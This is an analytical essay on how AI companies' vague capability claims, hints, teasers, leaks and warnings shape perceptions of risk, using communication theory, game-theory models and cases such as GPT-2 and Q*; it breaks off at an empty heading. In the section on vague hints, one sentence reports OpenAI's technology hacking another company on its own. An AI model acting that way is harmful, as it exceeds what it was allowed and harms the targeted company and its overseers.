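# How AI Companies' Vague Claims About Capabilities Affect Perceptions of Risk

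## What counts as strategic ambiguity about AI capabilities?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly make capability claims, which are explicit or implied statements about what an AI system can do. Some come with evidence that outsiders can examine, but many are hints, slogans, remarks to journalists, or warnings about models that only the company's own staff can use. Communication scholars use the term "strategic ambiguity" for vagueness that serves a speaker's purposes. Investors, voters and officials base their views of AI's dangers partly on capability claims, and few of them can test the systems themselves.

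Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told Forbes for a profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman* reports that he then qualified the claim as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, which has a longer extract, dates the revision to a few days later and adds his concession that AGI still needs "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". The revision turned a literal claim into a figurative one without telling anyone outside OpenAI what its systems could do.

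In October 2026 OpenAI published three results in mathematics and science. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) lists among them a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, a problem about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. OpenAI released the proof both as ordinary mathematics and in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). Pearl admits to having "zero idea" about one of the companion results, but people who understand the field can go through the argument line by line.

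Outsiders can check a proof without other evidence. Most capability claims are about how well a system performs across many tasks, and to check those, they need a description of the test, the score, and a model they can repeat the test on. Even the Kakeya proof leaves questions open, such as how often the same models fail on similar problems.

### Eisenberg's concept

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg set out the idea of strategic ambiguity in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). Eisenberg argued that people in organisations pursue several, often conflicting goals, and that a vague message sometimes serves them better than a clear one. Textbooks and consultants of the time treated clarity as the mark of good communication. Ambiguity promotes what Eisenberg called "unified diversity", makes organisational change easier, and protects positions of privilege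 by strengthening the impressions people already have of a speaker.

Each of these has a counterpart at an AI company. An engineer, a fund manager and a civil servant can all endorse "AGI that benefits humanity" while picturing different things. A company can change its research direction without announcing that it has abandoned the old one. The point about existing impressions is the most interesting for beliefs about risk. If Eisenberg was right, people interpret a vague message according to what they already think of its source, so the same hint should excite people who trust the company and confirm the suspicions of people who don't.

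Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, stress that ambiguity for Eisenberg arises between source, message and receiver. A speaker is clear to the degree that the listener understands what the speaker meant, so even detailed language can be ambiguous. "Our model leads on a graduate-level science benchmark" is precise to a specialist who knows the test, but it may suggest to a lay reader that the model can do science.

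Vague wording also lets speakers deny what they implied. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker explain innuendo with the example of a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but does not know whether the officer is corrupt. A veiled offer works on a corrupt officer but gives an honest officer too little evidence to act on. A chief executive who speaks to enthusiastic shareholders and wary regulators in the same interview faces a similar problem.

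Scholars disagree about how much intention strategic ambiguity requires. *Strategic ambiguity* (Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 empirical studies, defines it as a conscious decision, distinct from the confusion caused by poor communication. Eisenberg also stressed intention but allowed that a speaker might create an ambiguity by accident and then use it. Applied to AI companies, the term means wording or disclosure left vague on purpose so that different audiences can read it differently and the company commits to little, though that purpose is hard to establish.

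### Five forms

The loosest form is the vague hint, a remark that suggests a great advance without stating one. In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The word usually means the point at which machines progress faster than people can follow, and no agreed test could show whether that has happened. Altman spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own, and a listener may well take that hack, which investigators can examine, as proof that the singularity has arrived.

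A teaser points to a coming product or result without giving testable detail. In January 2025, Altman said OpenAI had "cool stuff" on the way while telling excited followers on X that the company had not built AGI (Fortune, 2025).

In a selective leak, part of what a company knows reaches the public unofficially, whether or not the company arranged it. An employee might tell a reporter that an internal model has passed a difficult private test, without sharing the test or the model's answers. The rumours Altman was denying were that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and people who saw them on X had no way to tell whether they were leaked or made up.

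Partial disclosure gives outsiders real evidence with important pieces missing, typically a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) without the method or the failures. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, reports that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, to get a better score for its marketing. Cheating is worse than omission, but a customer who saw only the score could not have known how Baidu obtained it.

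The remaining form is a developer's warning about an unreleased model that the public cannot use or test. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing the development and release of new models over concerns about security and alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). Readers can take such an announcement as evidence of a dangerous machine, as evidence of a careful company, or as an advertisement. A developer may also have sound reasons to hold back detail that would help attackers. Calling a warning ambiguous is a judgement about what outsiders can check and leaves the developer's motive open.

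### Ambiguity inside single words

A company can also be vague by using a single word that has more than one meaning. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) discuss polysemy, where a word has several related meanings. It is usually innocent, but becomes strategic when a speaker can convey one meaning to some listeners and deny having meant it. They coin the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using technically redefined words that evoke a familiar meaning while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one.

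The word "reasoning" is a good example of strategic ambiguity. In the technical literature, a language model reasons when it writes out intermediate text before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised the method, leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, despite its title. Developers then adopted the word in their technical reports, using "reasoning capabilities" to mean better scores on benchmarks. A lay reader pictures deliberation, but an engineer who is challenged on the claim can point to the intermediate text.

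The complaint about "understanding" dates to the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their code names such as UNDERSTAND, which he called wishful mnemonics. He suggested that they use a blank label such as G0034 and then try to convince somebody that the code implemented some part of understanding. Thais likewise argues that a researcher whose model did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, should report the exam result and not "language understanding".

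"AGI" has no agreed technical definition. On a podcast quoted by Windows Central, Altman said of the term that "we never defined that", and proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". OpenAI's 2018 charter does define AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but this leaves open which work counts. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that talk of AGI had nonetheless helped OpenAI raise billions and that the concept underpinned its partnership with Microsoft.

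LaCroix and colleagues do not require an intention to mislead. They argue that a researcher who borrows a loaded everyday word when a new one was available can foresee how the public will read it, and is responsible for continuing to use it. They concede that sciences often begin with everyday words and sharpen them later, but answer that this becomes risky once lay people and policymakers are listening. Their view of responsibility is reasonable, but the paper is weaker on effects, because it analyses texts and does not measure what readers infer from them. Its claim that glosslighting feeds both hype and panic is plausible but still needs evidence from audiences. An ambiguous word also does not show that the capability it describes is exaggerated. A system that proves an open conjecture, for example, has done something most people would call reasoning, whatever its internal process.

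### Lying, uncertainty and secrecy

Unlike a liar, who asserts something they believe to be false, a vague speaker can mislead without asserting anything false. This is possible because "what we mean can often be different from what we say", as the philosopher Sam Berstler puts it in MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*

Honest uncertainty is hard to separate from strategic vagueness, since developers often cannot predict what a model in training will do. The title of one study of strategic ambiguity, *They are always ambiguous when they don't know* (2023), links the two. Cappellaro and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which comes from missing information and shrinks with more facts, from ambiguity, which comes from unclear or competing meanings and remains unless someone clarifies them. A test can show whether a model can find flaws in a given piece of software, but no number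 of tests will settle whether the model is "AGI" until someone defines the term.

Secrecy differs from strategic ambiguity because a company that keeps a secret makes no claim about what it conceals. In practice the two overlap, most visibly when a developer announces that a model is dangerous and withholds it.

| | What the speaker knows | What the speaker tells outsiders | What would identify it |
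|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic ambiguity | More than the statement conveys | Words that fit several readings | Internal results from that date, and a record of why the speaker chose the wording |
| Lying | That the claim is false | A definite claim | Internal results that contradict it |
| Honest uncertainty | Little more than outsiders do | A hedged claim | Internal tests with missing or mixed results |
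| Secrecy | Something outsiders do not | Nothing on the point | Proof that the concealed results existed |

Nearly everything in the last column is internal to the company, though court cases, whistleblowers and auditors with access sometimes reveal it. Without them, outsiders can ask the speaker to choose one reading and see how they respond. Altman claimed AGI, then chose the weaker reading after the stronger one was already on record. The published quotations fit equally well with a calculated hint and with an exaggeration in an interview that he later corrected.

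### Distortion and its benchmark

Risk perception is how likely, and how serious, people judge a harm to be. Distortion is a gap, in either direction, between what people believe and what the best available evidence supports. Someone who calls the public too frightened of AI, or too relaxed, is only offering a competing opinion unless they name the evidence they are comparing the public's beliefs with.

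The standard for capability claims can be fairly strict. Thais counts a claim as empirically supported when it rests on properly designed, reproducible research, holds outside the original experiment, and is worded precisely. Independent evaluators can apply such a test before a release if the company gives them access. Otherwise the claim is tested later, when people use the product. Thais could judge Elon Musk's 2015 remark that self-driving was "almost" a solved problem because, years later, there were still only a handful of prototypes on the roads.

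The standards for judging distortion also go out of date. Thais (2024) counted claims that language models could reason among the more pernicious kinds of hype. That was defensible on the evidence available in 2024, but a reader who still believed it in late 2026, after the Kakeya proof was published, would be underrating the technology. A fair judgement of distortion therefore compares a belief with the evidence available at the time. A hint that later comes true may still have misled people when the speaker made it.

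Risk is harder to benchmark than capability. A test can show that a model finds software flaws, but the chance that this leads to a serious attack depends on who gets the model, what defenders do and how much the attackers needed it. Evaluators can measure little of this in advance. When even experts lack a firm estimate of a risk, observers can show that a company has misrepresented it only in the clearest cases.

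The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's promotional claims and presents them as dangers. For example, a commentator might predict mass unemployment because a chief executive hinted at AGI.

Three audiences act on these beliefs, and a mistaken belief harms each differently. Investors decide what a company is worth, often before its main product exists. The public decides whether to use the tools, how worried to be, and what to ask of politicians. Regulators decide which harms to guard against and how early to step in, sometimes for a model that nobody outside its developer has tried.

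## Why would a company hint instead of showing evidence?

Companies often hint at impressive results, even though they would seem to gain most by publishing the evidence. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's choices, have worked out several reasons for this. Their models differ in what keeps a speaker from exaggerating. Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that nobody can check, so only the speaker's own interests limit exaggeration. With verifiable disclosure, a speaker may stay silent, but listeners can check whatever the speaker reveals. A costly signal is an action that people believe because it would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it.

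### Cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a well-informed speaker can convey to a listener whose interests are somewhat different. Suppose the speaker is an AI company that knows how capable its new system is. The listener hears the company's message, estimates the system's capability and acts on that estimate. The company can send any message, true or not.

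Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, uses a standard version with simple numbers. The true capability, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants its estimate, a, to be accurate, and loses (a − θ)². The company wants the estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, and loses (a − θ − 0.1)². A company at 0.5 would like the listener to think 0.6 but not 0.9, perhaps because customers will soon use the product and see that the claim was exaggerated.

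The listener cannot rely on exact figures here. If the listener believed every figure, a company at 0.5 would announce 0.6. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the company would announce 0.7, and so on.

A coarser message does work. Let the company say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at x. On hearing "low", the listener's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, x/2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. A company exactly at x must be indifferent between the two words, because otherwise companies just beside the line would switch. That company wants an estimate of x + 0.1, so this figure has to fall halfway between the two estimates:

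x + 0.1 = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The listener estimates 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A company whose true figure is 0.2 wants the listener to estimate 0.3. It says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The company would exaggerate slightly if it could, but saying "high" would raise the estimate too far. A vague claim can therefore be credible where a precise one is not.

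With a bias of 0.1, there is no room for a third word. The same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three ranges would need a scale at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 long, and this scale has length 1. With a bias of 0.05 there is room for three words, and with a bias of 0.25 or more words convey no information. Crawford and Sobel proved the general pattern for a wide class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

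Both the company and its listeners do better with the two-word language than with no message. The listeners' average squared error falls from about 0.083 to about 0.031. Listeners who understand the company's motives are still often wrong about a particular system, since they estimate 0.65 for a system at 0.35 and for one at 0.95. But they are not too optimistic overall, because their average estimate is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which is the true average.

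The "high" range is more than twice as wide as the "low" one. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, from a Stanford course, Smith concludes from this that firms give more precise information when they do badly. His example of a vague statement is a manager saying that "the project is going well" without giving details.

This works only if the company's interests partly overlap with the listener's. If companies always want a higher estimate, whatever the truth, they will all use any word that raises estimates, and listeners will learn nothing from it. Smith models the company's aim as a balance between raising the estimate and keeping it accurate. The company might care about accuracy because it fears losing credibility later. An AI company that expects to release the system next month cares more about accuracy than one that is raising money for a system years away.

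Even a company that always promotes its products can sometimes give useful information by comparing them. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy one and doesn't care which. Praise for both is worthless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. In Wolitzky's example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, "our new system is better at programming than at writing" deserves more trust than "our new system is extraordinary".

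Words have meaning only by convention, and Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk* that speakers could use the names of football teams instead. If a company announces a breakthrough every month, regular listeners will learn that "breakthrough" means ordinary progress, but newcomers may not.

Laboratory results fit the theory fairly well. In the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), speakers conveyed less to listeners as the two sides' interests diverged, but they consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory implies. Many people seem to dislike lying even when it carries no penalty. It is uncertain whether this applies to a statement that a communications department has edited.

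### Verifiable disclosure

Some company statements are much easier to check than others. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) place 8-K filings, the reports that US-listed companies must make about major events, near the verifiable end of the range. Earnings forecasts are closer to cheap talk, because a "safe harbour" in US law protects many of them from lawsuits. Benchmark scores for a released system are closer to 8-K filings.

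In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. They concluded that such speakers end up disclosing what they know, because listeners assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 report their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by reporting. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, so more of them report, and this continues until only the weakest have nothing to gain. By the same argument, an AI developer that omits its score on a well-known test should look as if it had the worst score possible.

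Real speakers stay silent far more often than this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the examples of firms that withhold information affecting their value, defendants who decline to testify, and politicians who do not release old tax returns.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers might withhold information whose disclosure would move the share price without hurting the business. Outsiders do not know whether a manager has the information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has nothing to report.

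Suppose a company has evidence about its system half the time, and the system's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Companies with evidence publish it if the value is above some threshold T and otherwise say nothing. At the threshold, publishing and silence must be equally good, so T must equal the average value of all the silent companies:

T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × T).

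This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Out of 1,000 companies, 500 have no evidence, and their average value is 0.5. Of the 500 with evidence, about 207 hide it, and their average value is about 0.21. The average for all 707 silent companies is about 0.41, so listeners assign that value to any company that stays silent. A company that hides a system worth 0.1 is therefore valued at about four times its true worth, while companies with no evidence are slightly undervalued on average.

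The threshold depends on how likely outsiders think it is that the company has evidence. It would fall to about 0.24 if companies had evidence nine times in ten, and rise to about 0.49 if they had it one time in ten. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, a 2024 paper that adds shareholder lawsuits to Dye's framework, refers to "the ambiguity of silence". A developer that advertises how thoroughly it tests every system reduces this ambiguity, which makes its omissions look worse.

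Listeners in Dye's model reason perfectly about silence, but real listeners may not. If they assume that a silent company has an average system, worth 0.5, companies will hide any evidence of a value below 0.5. The systems of silent companies would then be worth about 0.42 on average, so listeners would be too optimistic. If listeners instead assume that a silent company's system is worthless, every company with evidence will publish it. Only companies without evidence would stay silent, and their systems would be worth 0.5 on average, so listeners would be too pessimistic.

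The other common explanation for silence is that disclosure has a cost. In a model Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, if a company's value is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, the company stays silent when its value is below 0.2. Smith suggests that cost is the likelier explanation when managers obviously have the information, and that Dye's explanation fits better when outsiders cannot tell whether they do, as with the results of a drug trial. AI has examples of both. A large developer has surely run the standard benchmarks on its system, but outsiders may not know whether it has tested for some rare and dangerous ability.

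A company that hints is trying to get more than 0.41 without publishing anything. In principle this should fail, because a company hiding a bad result can send the same hint without penalty. It can succeed if listeners are trusting, or if the company would be penalized for misleading them. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the cases between lies that carry no penalty and lies that are impossible. Courts impose some penalty, but Smith points out that investors who sue must show that they relied on a statement and lost money because of it. That is harder to show for "the project is going well" than for a false test score, so a vague claim exposes the company to less legal risk.

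### Costly signals

Dean explains that costs keep signals honest only when they differ between types of speaker. A long warranty is convincing because a manufacturer of unreliable cars would pay for many more repairs than a manufacturer of reliable ones.

Holding back or delaying an AI product can work in the same way. Suppose a developer warns that its new system is dangerous, delays it by three months, and gains trust worth 10 units. If it believes its warning, the delay loses it only 6 units, because it needed some of that time for repairs and would have risked lawsuits by releasing early. If it is bluffing, it loses 14, because it gives up three months of sales of a product it thinks is fine. Only the sincere developer delays, so observers can correctly infer that it believes its warning. But if the reward for seeming careful rises to 20, both delay, and observers learn nothing from the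 delay. Bluffing also becomes worthwhile if the developer loses little by waiting, for instance because the product is unfinished, the company lacks the computing capacity to serve many customers, or it can sell access privately in the meantime.

Outsiders can rarely see what a company gives up. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, finished its first day as a listed company with a market value of $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that day that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour, but "maybe let's only drive at 90" while it learns to do so safely. If that is accurate, the company is giving up a great deal. But nobody outside Anthropic can measure the 200, so he could have made the remark without the company holding anything back. Lost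 sales or a rival overtaking the company would be better evidence.

Being outspoken about safety can also hurt a company whether or not it is sincere. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its stance might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of how large the harm would be. Because a backlash would hurt a company that only posed as cautious about as much as a sincere one, it would discourage casual warnings without helping observers identify which of the remaining ones are sincere.

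Sharma (2026) proposes a more useful test in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, which Fortune published just before the share sale. Sharma notes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and advises investors to examine whether those people could still do so after a missed revenue target. A pause in such a quarter would cost a bluffing company the most, so it would be the most informative about whether the company is bluffing.

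### Several audiences at once

The worked examples above have one listener, but a chief executive's interview reaches shareholders, rivals, officials, employees and job applicants at once. A second audience can make a public claim more believable. Smith presents a 1994 model by Frank Gigler in which a manager needs to sell shares and also faces a competitor. A claim that demand is strong raises the share price, but it also encourages the competitor to produce more. Investors would ignore the claim if they heard it privately, because the manager always wants them to be optimistic. The competitor would also ignore a private message, because the manager always wants it to expect weak demand. When the manager speaks to both, the temptation to understate demand counters the temptation to overstate it, and a rough claim becomes credible.

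An AI company that boasts of a powerful system may attract investors but also provoke regulators. If regulators would act on the boast, investors have more reason to believe it, because the company is risking regulation by making it. That reason disappears if regulators would do nothing, or if the two audiences understand the claim differently, as they do under Eisenberg's strategic ambiguity. If investors read a phrase as "powerful" and officials read it as "responsible," the company wins over both without taking the risk that would have made its claim credible.

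A company may also hint because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. In a study summarised on CLS Blue Sky Blog, silence is the safest choice for a sender who is unsure of the receiver's preferences. An AI company, for example, may not know whether officials will see a system that finds software flaws as a national asset or a threat. A vague hint is nearly as safe as silence, and it still reaches people who will welcome the news.

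According to Smith's summary of the research, a firm tends to disclose good news that discourages competitors, such as its technical lead, and to hide good news that would attract them, such as strong demand for a product they also sell. News of an AI advance may discourage competitors by convincing them that they have fallen behind, but it may also attract them by showing that a problem is solvable and worth the money. A company with such news does best to advertise the result and hide the method.

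Employees, unlike most audiences, can compare public claims with what they see at work. They may also have a stake in optimism. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). Some contradict their employers anyway. Huamani reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Recruits share the stake in optimism but can't check a company's claims from the inside. Researchers who can choose between several laboratories presumably prefer the one that seems to be ahead, and hinting at a secret advance is an easy way to reach them.

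### Legitimate reasons for vagueness

A company may have to be vague even if it has nothing to hide from investors or the public. If its system finds serious flaws in widely used software, the company cannot publish them until someone has fixed them, because attackers would use them. Its most persuasive evidence is then what it has most reason to withhold. This justifies keeping the flaws themselves secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding how many there were or who confirmed them.

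A company may also withhold evidence to protect trade secrets. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) extended his earlier theory to information that would damage the business if disclosed, and used it to explain why firms disclose selectively. Smith cites research showing that firms often black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that managers on calls with analysts sometimes refuse questions about amounts, places and dates. AI companies have a similar reason to withhold details of their systems' training data and methods.

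A developer that hasn't finished testing is in the same position as Dye's manager with no evidence. Early scores may change as staff find mistakes in the test or run it more often, and publishing them could mislead people more than saying little. But a company with a bad result would also say it was still testing.

Securities law restricts what a company can say before it sells shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced in a few sentences that it had filed its registration statement with the SEC. It named the exchange and ticker symbol, said it had not yet decided the price or number of shares, and explained that it would make the offer only through a prospectus. The safe harbour for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering, so a confident prediction in that period carries more legal risk than usual. But the rules do not stop executives from making loose claims.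 OpenAI had filed its own confidential paperwork by 8 June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and Altman declared the singularity the following month.

Developers may also not know how a system in training will turn out, in which case an exact figure would suggest more certainty than they have. That uncertainty justifies giving a wide range, but not using undefined words. A developer can say that it expects a score between 60 and 80 on a named test, or that it sees a one-in-three chance of reaching a given milestone within a year. Outsiders can later check such forecasts, especially if the company makes many of them.

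### What evidence could check

The models have consequences that observers can look for once a product is available or a test result comes out.

| Model | What should happen if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Companies are more specific about disappointing results than about triumphs | Teasers of strong results contain as much detail as admissions of weak ones |
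| Cheap talk, with listeners who understand the speaker's motives | Hints move beliefs little, and the errors average out | Beliefs rise after a hint and regularly fall back after the release, or stay too low after accurate hints |
| Verifiable disclosure | When outsiders run the tests that a developer left out, the scores are usually worse than the published ones | The omitted scores are just as good |
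| Costly signals | Companies that delay lose sales, and later evidence tends to support their warnings | Delays cluster when the product is unfinished or computing capacity is short |

A single case is weak evidence, because each model describes tendencies and a company may have had a legitimate reason to be vague. The benchmark comparison is the easiest to make because outsiders can choose the tests themselves.

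Managers in ordinary industries disclose bad news more often than the standard disclosure models predict, and Smith cites a 2020 statistical study that found the models could not explain this. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they hold bad news back too long. An AI company that publishes an unflattering result about its own system may have the same motives.

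## How have hints and teasers compared with what was later released?

Nearly all the best-known cases come from OpenAI, which first drew wide attention in 2019 by declining to publish a language model. A company can be right about what an unreleased model can do but wrong about how dangerous it is, or the reverse, so the two claims need to be judged separately.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text) trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company wrote that GPT-2 "generates coherent paragraphs of text" and had set records on several benchmarks. It scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92 per cent.

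OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications". The misuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam.

Very little of OpenAI's claim about GPT-2's capabilities was vague. The company admitted that it had chosen the published samples by hand, that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. It was much less exact about the danger and gave no estimate of how likely each misuse was. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks when comparing the episode with Anthropic's 2026 decision to withhold its Mythos model, but OpenAI did not use that phrase.

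OpenAI then published GPT-2 in stages. It released a model about a quarter of the full size in May and another half the full size in August, while research partners studied the larger versions. By August OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had built equivalents. Two of the builders, at Brown University, published theirs with an explanation. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, pointed out that delaying the release protected people only if the model was hard to copy, and training the original had cost perhaps $50,000.

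The partners' results were mixed. In a Cornell University study, 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size model's 6.72, so the company saw little extra risk in releasing the full model.

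The lack of misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public had no access to the full model for the first six months and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Better evidence came five years later, when Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and a co-author of the announcement, reviewed its predictions in *Import AI 375* (2024). Clark found that every predicted misuse had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. The predictions omitted what is probably the most disruptive use of language models, the mass production of low-grade content for money. Clark also suspected that the slow release had encouraged other groups to build copies to prove OpenAI wrong.

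So OpenAI described GPT-2's abilities accurately and overstated its danger, at least in the short run. In 2025 the company took a similar view, presenting GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and attributing that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports an objection from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release. He said that none of the caution was based on that belief and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it.

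Both accounts have some support from 2019. The announcement gave the risk of fake text as the reason for the decision and did not mention a sudden jump. But in August, Clark told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). By 2025 OpenAI was releasing models quickly and had a reason to call its earlier restraint excessive, while Brundage was defending his own work.

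### How companies and newspapers built up the chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Anyone could test it, yet expectations still far exceeded what it could do. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how that happened between November 2022 and August 2024, using archived web pages of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles. Bareis chose the articles by hand from the newspaper's search results for "ChatGPT" (97 articles), "LLM" (large language model, 46 articles) and "chatbot" (723 articles), keeping those about the chatbots' abilities and their aftermath. Bareis then read all the material closely and labelled its recurring metaphors, motifs and storylines.

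OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything" on its early landing page, although ChatGPT could not look anything up and worked from text collected by 2021. Meta used almost the same invitation, while Google, IBM and the French company Mistral designed plainer pages. Bareis calls the omission of the chatbots' limits "strategic ignorance", because the companies presented a text predictor as a source of knowledge. Executives and investors also praised the products, and Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good". Bareis argues that the open letters of 2023, whose signatories called for a pause in AI development and compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, drew still more attention to the products they criticised.

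Journalists at the Times wrote of an "arms race" between technology giants, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Bareis concluded that the Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did.

Bareis's study is good evidence of where particular phrases came from but much weaker evidence of their effect. One researcher chose and labelled the articles, all from a single newspaper, and did not count how often each theme appeared or ask any readers what they believed. The study also defines hype as implausible exaggeration, so it cannot test whether the claims were exaggerated. Its list of technology figures includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who had no chatbot of their own to sell.

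### Q*

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. Reuters then reported a possible cause, in a story that RNZ ran as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023). Several researchers had reportedly written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI.

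The article made more cautious claims than its headline. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, had not seen the letter, and could not verify what Q* could do. The sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. Q* solved math problems at the level of grade-school students, and the excitement was about what it might become.

The technology site The Decoder noted that a source of The Verge contradicted the story almost at once, saying the board had never received such a letter. The Decoder also reported that Altman, asked about Q*, called it an "unfortunate leak", which implied that the project existed but revealed nothing else about it.

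Q* turned out to be real. In July 2024 Reuters reported (via TechCentral) that it had become a project called Strawberry, and that two sources had seen what OpenAI staff told them were demonstrations of Q* answering tricky questions. OpenAI released the result as o1 on 12 September 2024. In *OpenAI launches new series of AI models with 'reasoning' abilities*, Sriram, Paul and Tong (2024) traced o1 back to Q* and explained that it could break a problem into steps without being asked. By OpenAI's figures, o1 solved 83 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 per cent for its predecessor. People who dismissed Q* in 2023 because it could only do school arithmetic had underestimated it.

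Later accounts from people involved have not supported the suggestion that a dangerous discovery was the main reason for Altman's dismissal. In May 2026, at a trial over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Helen Toner, a member of the board that dismissed him, testified that there was "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) reported that she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the dismissal, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The claim about the discovery had also grown stronger as other outlets repeated it. Reuters had called the letter one factor among several, but Digital Trends later described Q* as the "linchpin" of Altman's removal.

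### Altman's hints

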